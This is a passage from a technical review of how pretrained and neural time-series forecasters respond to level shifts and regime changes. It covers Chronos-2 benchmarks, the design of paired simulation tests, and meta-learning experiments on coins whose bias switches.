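In the earlier spike calculation, after one new value of 10, the series had a 90% chance of returning to 0 and a 10% chance of a lasting shift. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the mean, 1, while one trained to minimise absolute error should forecast the median, which is close to 0.

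A median forecast barely moves until the probability of a shift passes 50%, then makes most of its move at once. A mean forecast moves in proportion to that probability. Two models that assign the same probability to a shift, given the same data, can therefore have different reaction times just because one forecasts the median and the other the mean.

The other quantiles contain information that the median leaves out. In this example, an ideal version of Chronos-2 would put its 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles near 10 and nearly all the others near 0. A chart of the median would show no change, even though the model had assigned some probability to a shift.

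Yu and colleagues show the difference with series that move between 0 and 1. When the series followed a fixed cycle, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and the first Chronos made similar forecasts. When each value was random, with equal chances of 0 and 1, TimesFM's forecasts moved towards the mean and Chronos-Bolt's towards the median, which in this case can be any number from 0 to 1. The first Chronos, which learned a probability for each bin, forecast either 0 or 1. Its forecasts looked more like the series, but the same tendency to pick one value sometimes led it to forecast an outlier of its own in the outlier experiment.

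### Tests on simple series

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, a set of deliberately simple tests for pretrained models. The tests use series generated from 28 processes, including straight lines, waves, pure noise and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto received 208 values of each series and forecast the next 48, without any training on these series.

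One of their measures is the share of forecasts that miss the outcome on the side of the historical mean. If a series has averaged 0 and the next value is 10, a forecast of 8 counts toward this share but 12 does not. A forecaster with no bias would score 0.5. On the trends and repeating patterns, Chronos-2 averaged 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80.

A similar bias after a level shift would slow the model's reaction, because the window's mean stays close to the old level for a long time. These scores are only indirect evidence of that. They come mainly from trends and waves, and they count misses without measuring their size, so a shortfall of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5.

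Five of the 28 processes are especially relevant to jumps. Two of these are fully predictable. A constant series never changes, and a staircase rises in regular steps, so its past shows when the next jump is due. Chronos-2 forecast both well, and still did after Ghoroghchian and her co-authors trained it further on simple trends. Success on a staircase shows that a model can continue a pattern of jumps, which is much easier than responding to a jump with no precedent.

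The other three processes have unpredictable jumps or spikes. A piecewise-constant series stays at one level for a while and then moves to another. Intermittent and impulse series have isolated bursts of activity. The table gives each model's average absolute error divided by the error of repeating the last value. It also includes a random walk for comparison. A score above 1 means the model's forecasts were worse than repeating the last value.

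| Series | What a forecaster can know | Chronos-2 | Moirai | Toto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | The current level, but not the next jump | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Intermittent | That most values are zero, but not when the next burst comes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Impulse | That spikes pass, but not when the next one comes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random walk | The current value, but not the next move | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

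All three models did worse on piecewise-constant series than a rule that repeats the last value. Ghoroghchian and colleagues caution that scores above 1 on unpredictable series need not indicate a fault, since the ideal forecast may be neither the last value nor the mean. The scores do show that a better simple forecast was available, though a model has to infer the kind of series from 208 values. The scores average over all forecast origins, whether the last jump came two steps earlier or 100, so they don't measure how quickly a model reacts to a jump.

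A forecaster could match the strong scores on the impulse series by always forecasting zero. If one step in eleven has a spike, that forecast has 0.55 times the error of repeating the last value. Chronos-2's average percentage error of 100% on both impulse and intermittent series suggests that it did roughly this, since forecasting zero gives exactly that error whenever the outcome isn't zero. Zero is a sensible median forecast for such series, but this means the tests reward a model for ignoring isolated large values, which is the wrong response to the first value of a new level.

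### When another series gives a warning

SimpleTimeBench also tests whether the models can use a leading variable. It gives each model a second series, an exact copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead, so the second series contains the whole answer, including the time and size of every jump. On piecewise-constant series, this copy reduced Chronos-2's relative error only from 1.14 to 1.08, while Moirai's and Toto's errors rose from 1.04 to 2.25. An unrelated second series also raised Moirai's and Toto's errors, to 2.07 in both cases. It is odd for two different networks to agree so closely, and the problem may lie partly in how the test supplied the extra series.

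Chronos-2 showed a similar weakness on real data. The test used hourly flow at two points on the Delaware River, where changes upstream reach the downstream gauge about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream data reduced the downstream error by 6% for Chronos-2 and by 24% for DLinear, a linear model with only 840 parameters. Chronos-2 was clearly more accurate before the upstream data was added, but afterward the two were almost equal. DLinear had the advantage of training on the river's history, whereas Chronos-2 had to infer the delay from its input window.

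After further training on noisy and irregular series with leading variables, Chronos-2's percentage error on impulse series fell from 100% to 31%. The architecture can therefore learn to use an advance signal, at least when the target series simply copies it.

Chronos-2 does much better when the second series includes future values. In the same study, it reproduced a random walk almost perfectly when given the future values of an identical series. Ansari and colleagues show a more realistic case, a shop that closes for an extended period. Sales alone don't show why they have dropped to zero, and the model's forecast range becomes very wide. When the model also receives a series marking which past and future days the shop is open, the range stays narrow during the closure and the forecast rises at the reopening. This is a single illustration, and it requires knowing the reopening date in advance.

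### Shifts inside the network

If a forecast adapts slowly to a shift, the network could have failed to detect the shift, or detected it but made little use of it. Choi and colleagues examined the first possibility by generating windows of 128 values. They left some windows unchanged and gave others a mean or variance shift halfway through, or a steady trend. They then passed the windows through Chronos-2 and two other pretrained models, MOMENT and TOTEM, and recorded each model's embedding, the vector that represents the whole window.

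To test whether these vectors contained information about the change, they trained a linear classifier to identify its type. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary summary statistics. At full strength, the mean moved by between 0.2 and 0.6, about three to eight times the standard deviation of the series. The classifier identified changes this large easily from any of the three models' vectors, and almost perfectly from the summary statistics alone.

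Differences between the methods appeared when the changes were smaller. Accuracy fell gradually for all methods, but Chronos-2's vectors remained the most informative, followed by MOMENT's, and both did better than the summary statistics. TOTEM failed much earlier, and the classifier began to mistake its mean shifts for no change. Chronos-2 and MOMENT still registered weak changes in variance.

These results make it unlikely that Chronos-2 misses large level shifts altogether. They are weaker evidence about how it reacts in the first few steps, because every shifted window contained 64 observations from the new regime. With that many, even the first Chronos could have forecast the jump from 0.1 to 100. The classifier also shows only that the vector contains the information, and Choi and his co-authors did not check whether the forecasts used it. Checking this requires forecasts at successive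 origins after a jump, as other researchers have done with smaller networks.

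## Testing the same series with and without a level shift

A tester can check whether a jump caused the large errors that follow it by forecasting the same series twice, once with the jump and once without. This comparison can rule out two other explanations, that the series was hard to forecast all along or that the steps after the jump were unusually noisy.

For *SynForecast*, researchers simulated 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, using a SARIMA model, which builds each value from recent values, values about a year earlier and random noise. They then generated the same series again with one level shift in each, three times as large as the median standard deviation of the series. Three methods forecast the last 18 observations of both versions from the first 126. The researchers tried six positions for the shift, from 72 observations before the end of the history to six steps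 into the forecast period, and ran the experiment five times with new series.

### Keeping the noise identical

A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A simple program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, so if it uses one to place a level shift, every later draw uses the next number along, and the shifted series gets different noise from the unshifted one. The comparison then mixes the effect of the shift with that of the different noise.

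SynForecast gives each series four seeds: one for the series itself and one each for change points, anomalies and missing values. It draws all four even if the user wants none of these changes, so adding a shift leaves the noise as it was. In earlier versions, some generators used one random sequence for all three kinds of change, so adding missing values could move a change point. The researchers reviewed 11 other generators and found none that guarantees an unchanged base series.

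Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect, because it removes much of the variation that comes from some series being harder to forecast than others. Suppose error scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across series. If a tester compares 300 shifted series with 300 different unshifted ones, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.04. If the tester uses the same 300 series twice, and the two scores for each series have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is 0.009. An unpaired test would need 20 times as many series to be as precise.

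### Measuring the error on the unshifted scale

An error of 5 is small for a series that moves by hundreds and large for one that moves by tenths. To average over many series, the experiment uses the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecast / average absolute change from the same month a year earlier, over the history

If the history changes by 4 units on average from one year to the next and the forecasts miss by 6 on average, the MASE is 1.5. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the measure in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* with a slightly different denominator, the average change from one observation to the next. They wanted to replace measures that divide by the actual value or by another method's error at a single step. Those measures become infinite or undefined when a series contains zeros or repeats a value, as sales data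 often do.

The MASE denominator has to come from the unshifted series. A level shift in the history makes 12 of the 114 year-on-year changes much larger, which raises the denominator and makes every forecast look better. In this experiment the increase would be about 18%, so the MASE of a method with unchanged forecast error would fall from 1.01 to about 0.86. *Robustness testing with known ground truth*, a guide from Nixtla, which develops SynForecast, warns about the same effect with spikes.

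### How three methods responded

Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month in the last observed year. AutoETS chooses a form of exponential smoothing, with a trend or seasonal pattern where appropriate, and fits it to the whole history. NHITS is a small neural network that receives only the last 18 observations. The table shows how much the shift increased MASE.

| Observations since the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
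|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| None (shift comes after six forecast steps) | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |
| MASE without any shift | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |

The bottom row of increases shows how much the error rises when no method could have known about the shift. All three methods forecast the first six steps at the right level and the other 12 at the old one. Scaling these increases from 12 steps to 18 gives a rough estimate of how much the error would rise if a method missed the shift completely, which is 1.7 for Seasonal Naive, 1.9 for AutoETS and 2.0 for NHITS.

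Seasonal Naive's results depend on how many of the 18 forecast steps are still at the old level. After one observation at the new level, it forecasts one step at the new level and 17 at the old one. After six observations, 12 steps are still at the old level, because the last six forecasts repeat the first six. The increases in error, 1.620 and 1.140, are almost exactly in the ratio of 17 to 12. After 12 observations, a full year at the new level, the shift no longer has any effect.

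AutoETS recovers much faster. After one new observation, its extra error is still about three quarters of that from a complete miss, but after six it is only 8%. A small extra error of 0.07 remains even after 72 observations, when the old level should no longer directly affect exponential smoothing forecasts. This is probably because AutoETS fits its smoothing weights to the whole history. A past jump favours higher weights, which make the forecasts noisier long after the jump's direct effect has gone.

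NHITS has the lowest error without a shift, but its error increases the most just after one. It has 95% of the cost of a complete miss after one observation and 70% after six. An 18-step moving average would still be 94% and 67% of the way from the new level at those points, so NHITS adapts about as slowly as a plain average of its window. (The researchers report average errors only, so the shape of its forecasts may have been quite different.)

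The increase of 0.334 after 18 observations is harder to interpret. By then the whole window is at the new level, so the shift should have little effect on the forecast. The standard error is 0.229 with only five runs, so the true effect could easily be zero. Alternatively, the network may have learned from too few examples. The researchers do not report whether they trained NHITS on the shifted series. If they did, the history contained no complete example of what follows 18 observations at the new level, whereas with 36 observations each series contained one.

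The three methods are also much smaller than the pretrained models in current use. The NHITS networks in SynForecast have fewer than 200,000 parameters, about 700 times fewer than Chronos-2, and results from an 18-observation window are weak evidence about a model that can receive 8,192. All the series come from one kind of simulation, and each has a single shift of the same size. *SynForecast* also declares a competing interest, because its authors work at Nixtla and two of them helped to develop NHITS. But the results don't obviously favour NHITS, and the researchers have published the code and the individual results.

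### Building a test for a series that goes quiet and jumps

To tell whether a forecaster recognised a lasting shift or just copied the latest value, the tester needs several versions of each series with the same noise, rather than a single pair.

Suppose a simulated series has 300 steps. It begins with large seasonal swings around 0, then goes quiet, leaving only noise with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster sees the first 282 steps and forecasts the other 18. The tester makes four versions, here with a change of 10 at step 251:

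| Version | What the tester adds to the series |
|---|---|
| No change | Nothing |
| Lasting jump | 10 at every step from 251 onward |
| Spike | 10 at step 251 only |
| Gradual ramp | 1 at step 242, 2 at step 243 and so on up to 10 at step 251, then 10 at every later step |

The version without the level shift shows what the model forecasts after a quiet stretch alone. If the series had large swings earlier, the model may forecast their return, and without this control the tester might mistake that for a response to the shift.

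The series with the spike and the series with the lasting jump are identical through step 251, so a forecaster cannot yet tell them apart. Testing on both prevents the last-value rule from scoring well just by copying the 10. The useful comparison starts at step 252, when a good forecaster should begin to treat the two series differently.

The ramp and the lasting jump are identical from step 251 onward, so the forecaster has to predict the same values in both. If its errors are equally large in both versions long after the change, it probably has trouble with the new level itself, perhaps because 10 is outside the range it handles well. If the errors are large only after the jump, the abruptness is the cause. Just after step 251, the ramp can cause a separate error, because the forecaster may continue the slope beyond 10.

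SynForecast can produce most of these changes. Nixtla's *Changepoint injection* explains how to set the position and size of a lasting jump, and two opposite changes in trend make a ramp. Nixtla's *Anomaly injection* covers spikes, but the usual settings control what share of points become spikes, not which ones, so it is easier to add a single spike by hand. In the anomaly settings, a "level shift" ends after a set number of steps, so a lasting shift requires the change point settings.

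### What to vary

The quiet stretch should be shorter than the context window in some tests and longer in others. If it is longer, the window contains no sign that the series was ever active. A quiet window also lowers the highest value the first Chronos model can forecast, so the length of the quiet stretch may matter more than the size of the jump.

Changing the length of the quiet stretch also changes the denominator of MASE. Suppose the year-on-year changes average 8 in the active stretch and 1 in the quiet one. If half of these changes are quiet, the denominator is 4.5, and an error of 9 gives a MASE of 2. If three quarters are quiet, the denominator is 2.75 and the same error gives 3.3. The forecaster would appear to do worse after longer quiet stretches even if its forecasts were the same. If the history is constant, the denominator is zero and MASE is undefined. Dividing every error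 by the standard deviation of the noise is safer, and the tester knows this value because the series is simulated.

The jump should also be a multiple of that standard deviation, for example one, three and ten times. A jump of 10 is obvious in a series with a standard deviation of 1 and almost invisible in one with a standard deviation of 50. If both receive the same jump, the test mostly measures which series is quieter. SynForecast's default spike is ten units whatever the scale of the series. The R functions in *Anomaly Creation* make the change a percentage of the current value, which fails for a quiet series near zero because a 50% jump from 0.02 is only 0.01. The SynForecast experiment uses the median standard deviation, which still makes the shift relatively larger for quiet series than for noisy ones.

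The tester also has to specify which standard deviation the shift is measured in. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals, adds a jump of 5 to a series in which each value keeps 80% of the previous one and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The jump is five times the standard deviation of the noise but only three times that of the series, because each value also carries over some of the earlier noise. The paper tests a jump in the mean, a doubling of the noise, and both at once, which is useful when real shifts tend to bring more volatility.

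To vary the distance between the change and the forecast origin, the tester can move the change and leave the origin at step 282. A change at step 251 gives the forecaster 32 observations of the new level, and a change at step 282 gives it one. The quiet stretch should move by the same amount so that its length stays the same. Moving the change is better than moving the origin because the forecaster always has to predict the same 18 steps with the same noise. With three lengths of quiet stretch, three jump sizes and six distances, each simulated series needs 180 versions. In a panel used for training, the change should also come at a different step in each series, since a network could otherwise learn when to expect it.

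### Checking the test itself

A tester can check the procedure by placing the change after the forecast origin. The forecaster then receives the same history in every version with an abrupt change, so its forecasts must be identical. If they differ, the forecaster has received information from the future or the procedure contains another error. Lin and colleagues ran this check in a separate paired experiment on groups of related series, and all 120 pairs of forecasts matched bit for bit. They also ran their whole procedure on two identical copies of the data and found a difference of exactly zero in all 400 cases. A model that draws random paths, like the first Chronos, passes such checks only if the tester fixes its random seed.

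The tester must also decide whether to refit each forecaster on the changed series. Refitting tests how a whole procedure copes with a shift in its data, as in the AutoETS results. Keeping the parameters fixed tests only what a model can do with new values in its window. Lin and colleagues keep the two kinds of result apart, because a refitted method may do better simply by having learned from the new regime. (SynForecast can also leave whole families of series out of the training data, which helps when the question is what a model has seen before.)

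With 180 versions and several forecasters, some striking differences will appear by chance. Lin and colleagues selected five patterns from a first run, fixed in advance how they would test them, and repeated the experiment on three new batches of simulated series. Only one pattern held clearly in all three. For another, they had expected frequent regime switches to push short-range forecasts further from the best possible forecast, but the forecasts moved closer to it in every batch. A tester should therefore use one set of seeds to look for patterns and a fresh set to confirm them.

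Rerunning a simulation with new random seeds cannot show whether the simulated data resemble real data. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) uses 48 real series as its main evidence and seven simulated processes, including separate ones for abrupt and gradual change, as a diagnostic supplement.

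## Neural networks predicting a coin whose bias switches

If a coin's bias changes according to a known rule, researchers can sometimes calculate the best possible forecast exactly. They can then train a neural network on flips from the same source and measure how close its forecasts come to the best possible ones. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues did this with five kinds of network in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), and several later studies extend the approach.

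The coin gives a 1 or a 0 at each step, and its bias is the probability of a 1. The bias stays fixed within a regime and jumps to a new value at each change point, with no signal to the forecaster. Information theorists call this a piecewise stationary source. The forecaster outputs a probability that the next flip is a 1, so the horizon is always one step.

Change points are harder to detect in coin flips than in the jump from 0 to 10, where the first new value was enough. If a coin's bias moves from 0.5 to 0.9, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 19 flips at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

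### Counting flips across a change point

The simplest benchmark is the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov:

probability of a 1 = (number of 1s so far + ½) / (number of flips so far + 1)

This is the exact Bayesian forecast for a coin with a fixed but unknown bias under a Beta(½, ½) prior. That prior favours lopsided coins, and about 41% of the coins drawn from it have a bias below 0.1 or above 0.9.

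Suppose the coin gives 100 zeros, its bias changes at step 101, and it then gives ten ones. The KT estimator now estimates the probability of another one as 10.5/111, or about 0.09. The KT Oracle, a baseline which is given the change points, resets its counts at step 101 and estimates 10.5/11, or about 0.95. Without the reset, the estimate would take 100 ones in a row to reach 0.5, one for each earlier zero.

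Genewein and colleagues score forecasts by log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, measured in bits. The KT estimator gives the first 1 after the change a probability of 0.005, for a loss of 7.7 bits. The oracle gives it 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Over all ten ones, the KT estimator's total loss is 48 bits and the oracle's is 2.5 bits.

Instantaneous regret is the forecaster's expected log loss on the next flip minus that of a predictor that knows the coin's current bias. If the bias is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.5, it is 0.53 bits. Cumulative regret is the sum over the whole sequence. Only a forecaster that knows both the change points and the biases can have zero cumulative regret, so even the KT Oracle has some. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) shows that the KT estimator's extra loss over a single regime of n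 flips is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, or 5 bits for 256 flips.

### Why training leads towards Bayesian forecasts

To train a network, Genewein and colleagues repeatedly drew change points and biases, generated a sequence of flips from them, gave the network only the flips, and adjusted its parameters to reduce its log loss on that sequence.

A simpler case shows why training pushes a network towards the Bayesian forecast. Suppose half the training coins have a bias of 0.2, the other half have a bias of 0.8, and none of them ever changes. Among sequences that start with a 1, 68% continue with another 1, so a network minimises its loss by forecasting 0.68 after a first 1. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The first 1 raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 50% to 80%, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The frequencies in the training data already follow Bayes' rule, so a network can learn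 the Bayesian forecast without having the rule built in.

The argument also holds for coins whose bias switches. The best forecast after 100 zeros followed by ten ones is the share of such sequences that continue with a 1, and this share accounts for every possible change point. No training run contains enough copies of that exact sequence to estimate the share by counting, so the network has to generalise from similar sequences.

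The training data come from a Bayesian mixture, an average over all possible sources weighted by how often the experimenter draws them. A network's expected loss exceeds the mixture's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only if their forecasts are identical. A network can reach this minimum loss only if some setting of its parameters represents the mixture and training finds that setting. The network also needs memory, since without it the forecast at step 111 would be the same whatever the first 110 flips were. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts only through its memory of earlier flips.

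Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how precisely networks learn the prior. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On test coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors was 2.290 bits.

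### Two exact benchmarks

The KT Oracle has information that a real forecaster lacks. Partition Tree Weighting and LIN receive only the flips and average over possible sets of change points. Each has the lowest possible expected regret if the change points are distributed as it assumes.

Partition Tree Weighting assumes that the second half of the sequence starts a new regime with probability ½. If it does, each half is split at its middle with probability ½, and so on down to single flips. The method therefore considers only some combinations of change points. A sequence of four flips can have a change point at any of steps 2, 3 and 4, which gives eight combinations, and the method considers five of them. Because of this restriction, its computing time grows only slightly faster than the length of the sequence.

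LIN, which Willems introduced in 1996, considers every combination of switch points, and its computing time grows with the square of the sequence's length. It assumes that a regime that has lasted r flips ends there with probability 1/(2r), which is 50% after one flip, 5% after ten and 0.5% after 100. Bayesian online changepoint detection with a constant hazard uses the same probability however long the regime has lasted.

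A small calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. If a combination of change points has prior probability w, averaging adds at most log₂(1/w) bits to the loss of a forecaster that knew the combination. Adding the KT limit for each regime gives an upper limit on cumulative regret:

| Sequence of 256 flips | Partition Tree Weighting | LIN |
|---|---|---|
| No change point | 6 bits | 10 bits |
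| One change point, at step 129 | 12 bits | 26 bits |
| One change point, at step 101 | 34.5 bits | 25 bits |

A change at step 101 adds about as much to LIN's loss as one at step 129. Partition Tree Weighting treats step 129 as the most likely place for a change, but none of the combinations of change points it considers has a single change at step 101. Any combination that includes step 101 must also include steps 65, 97, 105, 113 and 129, and the method estimates the bias afresh after each change point.

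### Four ways to place the change points

Genewein and colleagues built their training and test data from four distributions of change points. For each sequence, they drew the change points, then a bias for each regime from the Beta(½, ½) prior, then the flips. The averages in the table follow from the rules for drawing regimes.

| Distribution | Rule | Average change points in 256 flips | Sequences with none |
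|---|---|---|---|
| Regular periodic | Every regime has the same length, here 20 flips | 12 | 0% |
| Random uniform | Each regime is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 256 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| Partition Tree Weighting prior | Fair coin tosses decide whether to split the sequence, then each half, and so on | 4 | 50% |
| LIN prior | A regime that has lasted r flips ends with probability 1/(2r) | 17 | 3.5% |

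LIN's change points cluster near the start of the sequence. The chance of a change is 18% after the tenth flip but only about 3.5% near the end.

The regular periodic distribution is a poor test of detection because a network can learn when the changes occur. If the bias changes at steps 21, 41, 61 and so on in every training sequence, the best strategy is to discard the old flips every 20 steps, regardless of their outcomes. All five architectures learned this quite reliably and matched the regret of the KT Oracle, which knows the change points.

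Such a network might even appear to adapt to changes at other times. Suppose it resets its counts every 20 flips, and a coin that has always given zeros starts giving only ones at step 31. By step 40, the network has counted ten zeros and nine ones since its last reset, and it puts the probability of another 1 at 0.475. One step later it resets on schedule, and it soon gives ones a high probability. A chart would show a recovery soon after the change, although the network never detected it. Varying both the time of the first change and the lengths of the regimes would reveal that the resets follow a fixed schedule.

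### When training and test data match

The five architectures differ in how they retain information about earlier flips. A plain recurrent network updates a set of numbers after each flip. An LSTM (long short-term memory) adds gates that control what it keeps and discards. The next two are these same networks with a stack, an extra memory that they read from the top. The fifth is a transformer, which uses attention to access all the earlier flips. Genewein and colleagues trained each architecture from ten random initialisations on sequences of 256 flips, and tested it on 10,000 new sequences of the same length.

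Every design came close to the optimal regret on its training distribution with its best initialisation, though the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on data from the Partition Tree Weighting prior. The designs differed more in their typical runs than in their best ones, which suggests that some are harder to train. On the LIN prior, every network matched the exact method almost perfectly from every initialisation. The researchers had no exact benchmark for the random uniform distribution, but the networks trained on it outperformed LIN there.

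Foucault and Meyniel (2021) tested networks on hidden switches before Genewein and colleagues did. Their paper, *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, used a coin whose bias could change at any step with a fixed probability. Gated networks with only 11 recurrent units achieved 99% of the possible improvement over chance. The delta rule, which is the same as exponential smoothing, was ten times further from the optimum than these networks.

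They also measured how the networks adapted by dividing each change in the forecast by the error that had just occurred. This ratio is equivalent to the smoothing weight. In the gated networks, it rose after a change point and then fell again, almost exactly as in the Bayesian calculation. These networks had learned the kind of adjustment that Trigg and Leach tried to build into smoothing by hand.

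This also makes it less likely that the network has merely found one good fixed weight, which average regret alone might not rule out. But Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not prove that the network calculates probabilities for possible change points, since different internal calculations can produce the same forecasts.

Other papers study richer problems. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), large LSTMs and transformers reached optimal performance on sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can match the best possible growth rate of regret when repeatedly choosing among options whose pay-offs change. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) covers regression tasks with one change.

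These results don't show how well large networks predict real data, for which the Bayes-optimal forecast is usually impossible to calculate. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, note that networks match this forecast exactly only under ideal conditions, and cite tests in which large language models systematically deviated from Bayesian behaviour.

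### When the change points follow another rule

To test how much the networks depended on their training distribution, Genewein and colleagues took the ones trained on the Partition Tree Weighting prior or the LIN prior and tested them on random uniform regimes. The coins and sequence length stayed the same, so only the placement of the change points differed from training.

The networks trained on the LIN prior again had almost the same regret as the exact LIN method. Networks of the same designs beat LIN on this test when trained on random uniform regimes, so the difference came from the training data rather than a limit on what the networks could represent.

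The networks trained on the Partition Tree Weighting prior did slightly better than the exact method. However, those that had matched the method most closely on its own data tended to do worse on the new data, so the result isn't evidence of a more general ability to adapt. The upper limits calculated above suggest that a change at an arbitrary step can worsen the exact method's predictions far more than one in the middle. A network that copies the method well also copies this weakness, so a less accurate copy may do better on the new data by accident.

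Feder and Urbanke tested the extreme case, transformers trained only on sequences generated by fixed rules. Each symbol had two independent parts, and each part had a rule that set the probabilities of its next value based on its current one. In the tests, they replaced one or both rules after 256 symbols. The network's regret jumped and then declined slowly, tracking that of a Bayesian predictor that assumes the rules never change. When both rules changed, the extra regret 768 symbols later was still 0.350 bits per symbol, close to the predicted 0.345.

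The KT estimator behaves this way without a reset. The network kept averaging in symbols from the old regime because, in its training data, old symbols had always been as informative as new ones. An attention mechanism can ignore old data, but doing so doesn't improve its predictions in training if the sources never change.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave large language models 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 flips of one with a 25% chance. The models had no special training for this task. Their forecasts were closer to Bayesian updating that shrinks old counts by a constant factor at each new flip than to updating that keeps them in full.

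The best-fitting factor varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.88, which corresponds to a smoothing weight of 0.12 and a memory of about eight flips. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct it was 0.31, a memory of less than two flips, so its forecast mostly followed the latest outcome. Gupta and colleagues observe that models further trained to follow instructions generally have shorter memories. This was true of the Gemma and Llama pairs in their table, but the Mistral pair showed the opposite.

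Forgetting at a constant rate is a cruder strategy than the one Foucault and Meyniel found in their small networks. Veness and colleagues found that constant-rate forgetting had higher regret than Partition Tree Weighting on coins with randomly placed change points, whether the changes were few or many. The fitted factors don't show whether a language model forgets faster after a surprising run of flips, because the fitting method assumes a constant rate.

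### Longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on 256-flip sequences from the Partition Tree Weighting prior and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, with 1,000 at each length. All the networks fell further behind the exact method as the sequences grew, but their forecasts did not collapse. The LSTM, with or without a stack, held up best.

One LSTM example shows the effect of the training schedule. On a sequence of 512 flips with no change points, the network's predictions were worst relative to the exact method's around steps 128 and 384. In training, changes had been most likely in the middle of the sequence, and the network apparently still predicted as if one were likely there. For a sequence of 512 flips, the exact method gives the highest probability to a change around step 256, the new middle. When a change did occur there, the networks had given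 it too low a probability.

The longer test sequences also have much longer regimes than the training sequences. Under the Partition Tree Weighting prior, the average number of change points rises only from four in 256 flips to six in 4,096, which is one per 64 flips in training and one per 683 in the longest test.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Networks trained on sequences of 32 flips did worse on both shorter and longer sequences than networks trained on the length being tested. Exceeding the training length cannot explain the worse results on shorter sequences, so the different placement of change points must account for at least part of the problem.

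A cleaner test of sequence length would use the LIN prior or a constant hazard, since neither depends on the total length. The first 256 flips of a longer sequence would then follow the same distribution as the training data. With a constant hazard, regimes would also be about as long as in training.

In the 512-flip example without a change, the transformer's forecasts also got worse from about step 256, where the training length ended. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) describes a similar pattern in *Learning Universal Predictors*, where transformers were often the best models up to the training length and often the worst beyond it. It suggests that the cause may be the fixed code that marks each symbol's position, since the codes for later positions never appeared in training. But Genewein and colleagues used relative codes, which mark the distance between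 symbols, and their transformer's forecasts still got worse, so relative codes alone are apparently not enough to prevent the problem.

### Rare patterns and deliberate surprises

Near-optimal average regret can also hide large errors within the training distribution. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected loss, averaged over all training environments, is within η bits of the optimum. In an environment with prior weight w, its cumulative error can still exceed the ideal Bayesian predictor's by an amount of order η/w. If η is 0.1 and a pattern of change points appears in one training sequence in 1,000, the excess can be on the order of 100. Errors on that pattern have a weight of only 1/1,000 in the average loss, so training does little to correct them.

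The same theory covers some off-distribution tests. If no environment is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the average excess error is at most of order log C + Cη. A moderate change in the frequency of familiar patterns therefore adds limited error to an accurate predictor. The bound does not cover a pattern that has no weight in training, such as a single change at step 101 under the Partition Tree Weighting prior. Li and Teng also leave open how predictors perform on sequences longer than those in training.

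An exact algorithm may have a guarantee that holds for every sequence, including adversarial ones, but a network that imitates the algorithm does not necessarily inherit that guarantee. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment with multiplicative weights, which combines the advice of several experts and gives less weight to those that make mistakes. In one of two training runs, a transformer's probabilities differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.002 on average. After 500 rounds, the transformer's regret was 1.51, compared with 1.39 for the algorithm.

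The researchers then let an adversary choose each outcome after seeing the transformer's forecast. The transformer's regret rose to 47 within 500 rounds, whereas the exact algorithm's regret cannot exceed 1.39 on any sequence.

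## Transformers trained on sequences with one change of rule

In the coin experiments, the networks had only one quantity to track. Many outcomes depend on other inputs, as electricity demand depends on temperature, and a regime shift can change that relationship. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, by Carson Dudley, Yutong Bi and colleagues, studies a simple version of this problem. Each sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of input numbers. One linear rule, plus noise, turns x into y up to an unknown point, and a second linear rule applies after that. The network receives the earlier pairs and a new x, and must forecast the matching y.

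Transformers can forecast well when the rule never changes. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer trained on many linear rules with 20 inputs forecast about as well as least squares, the standard method of fitting such a rule. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, so it inferred each new rule from the input-output pairs in its context window, which is called in-context learning.

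If the rule changes once at an unknown point, the best forecast under squared error is an average over the possible change points:

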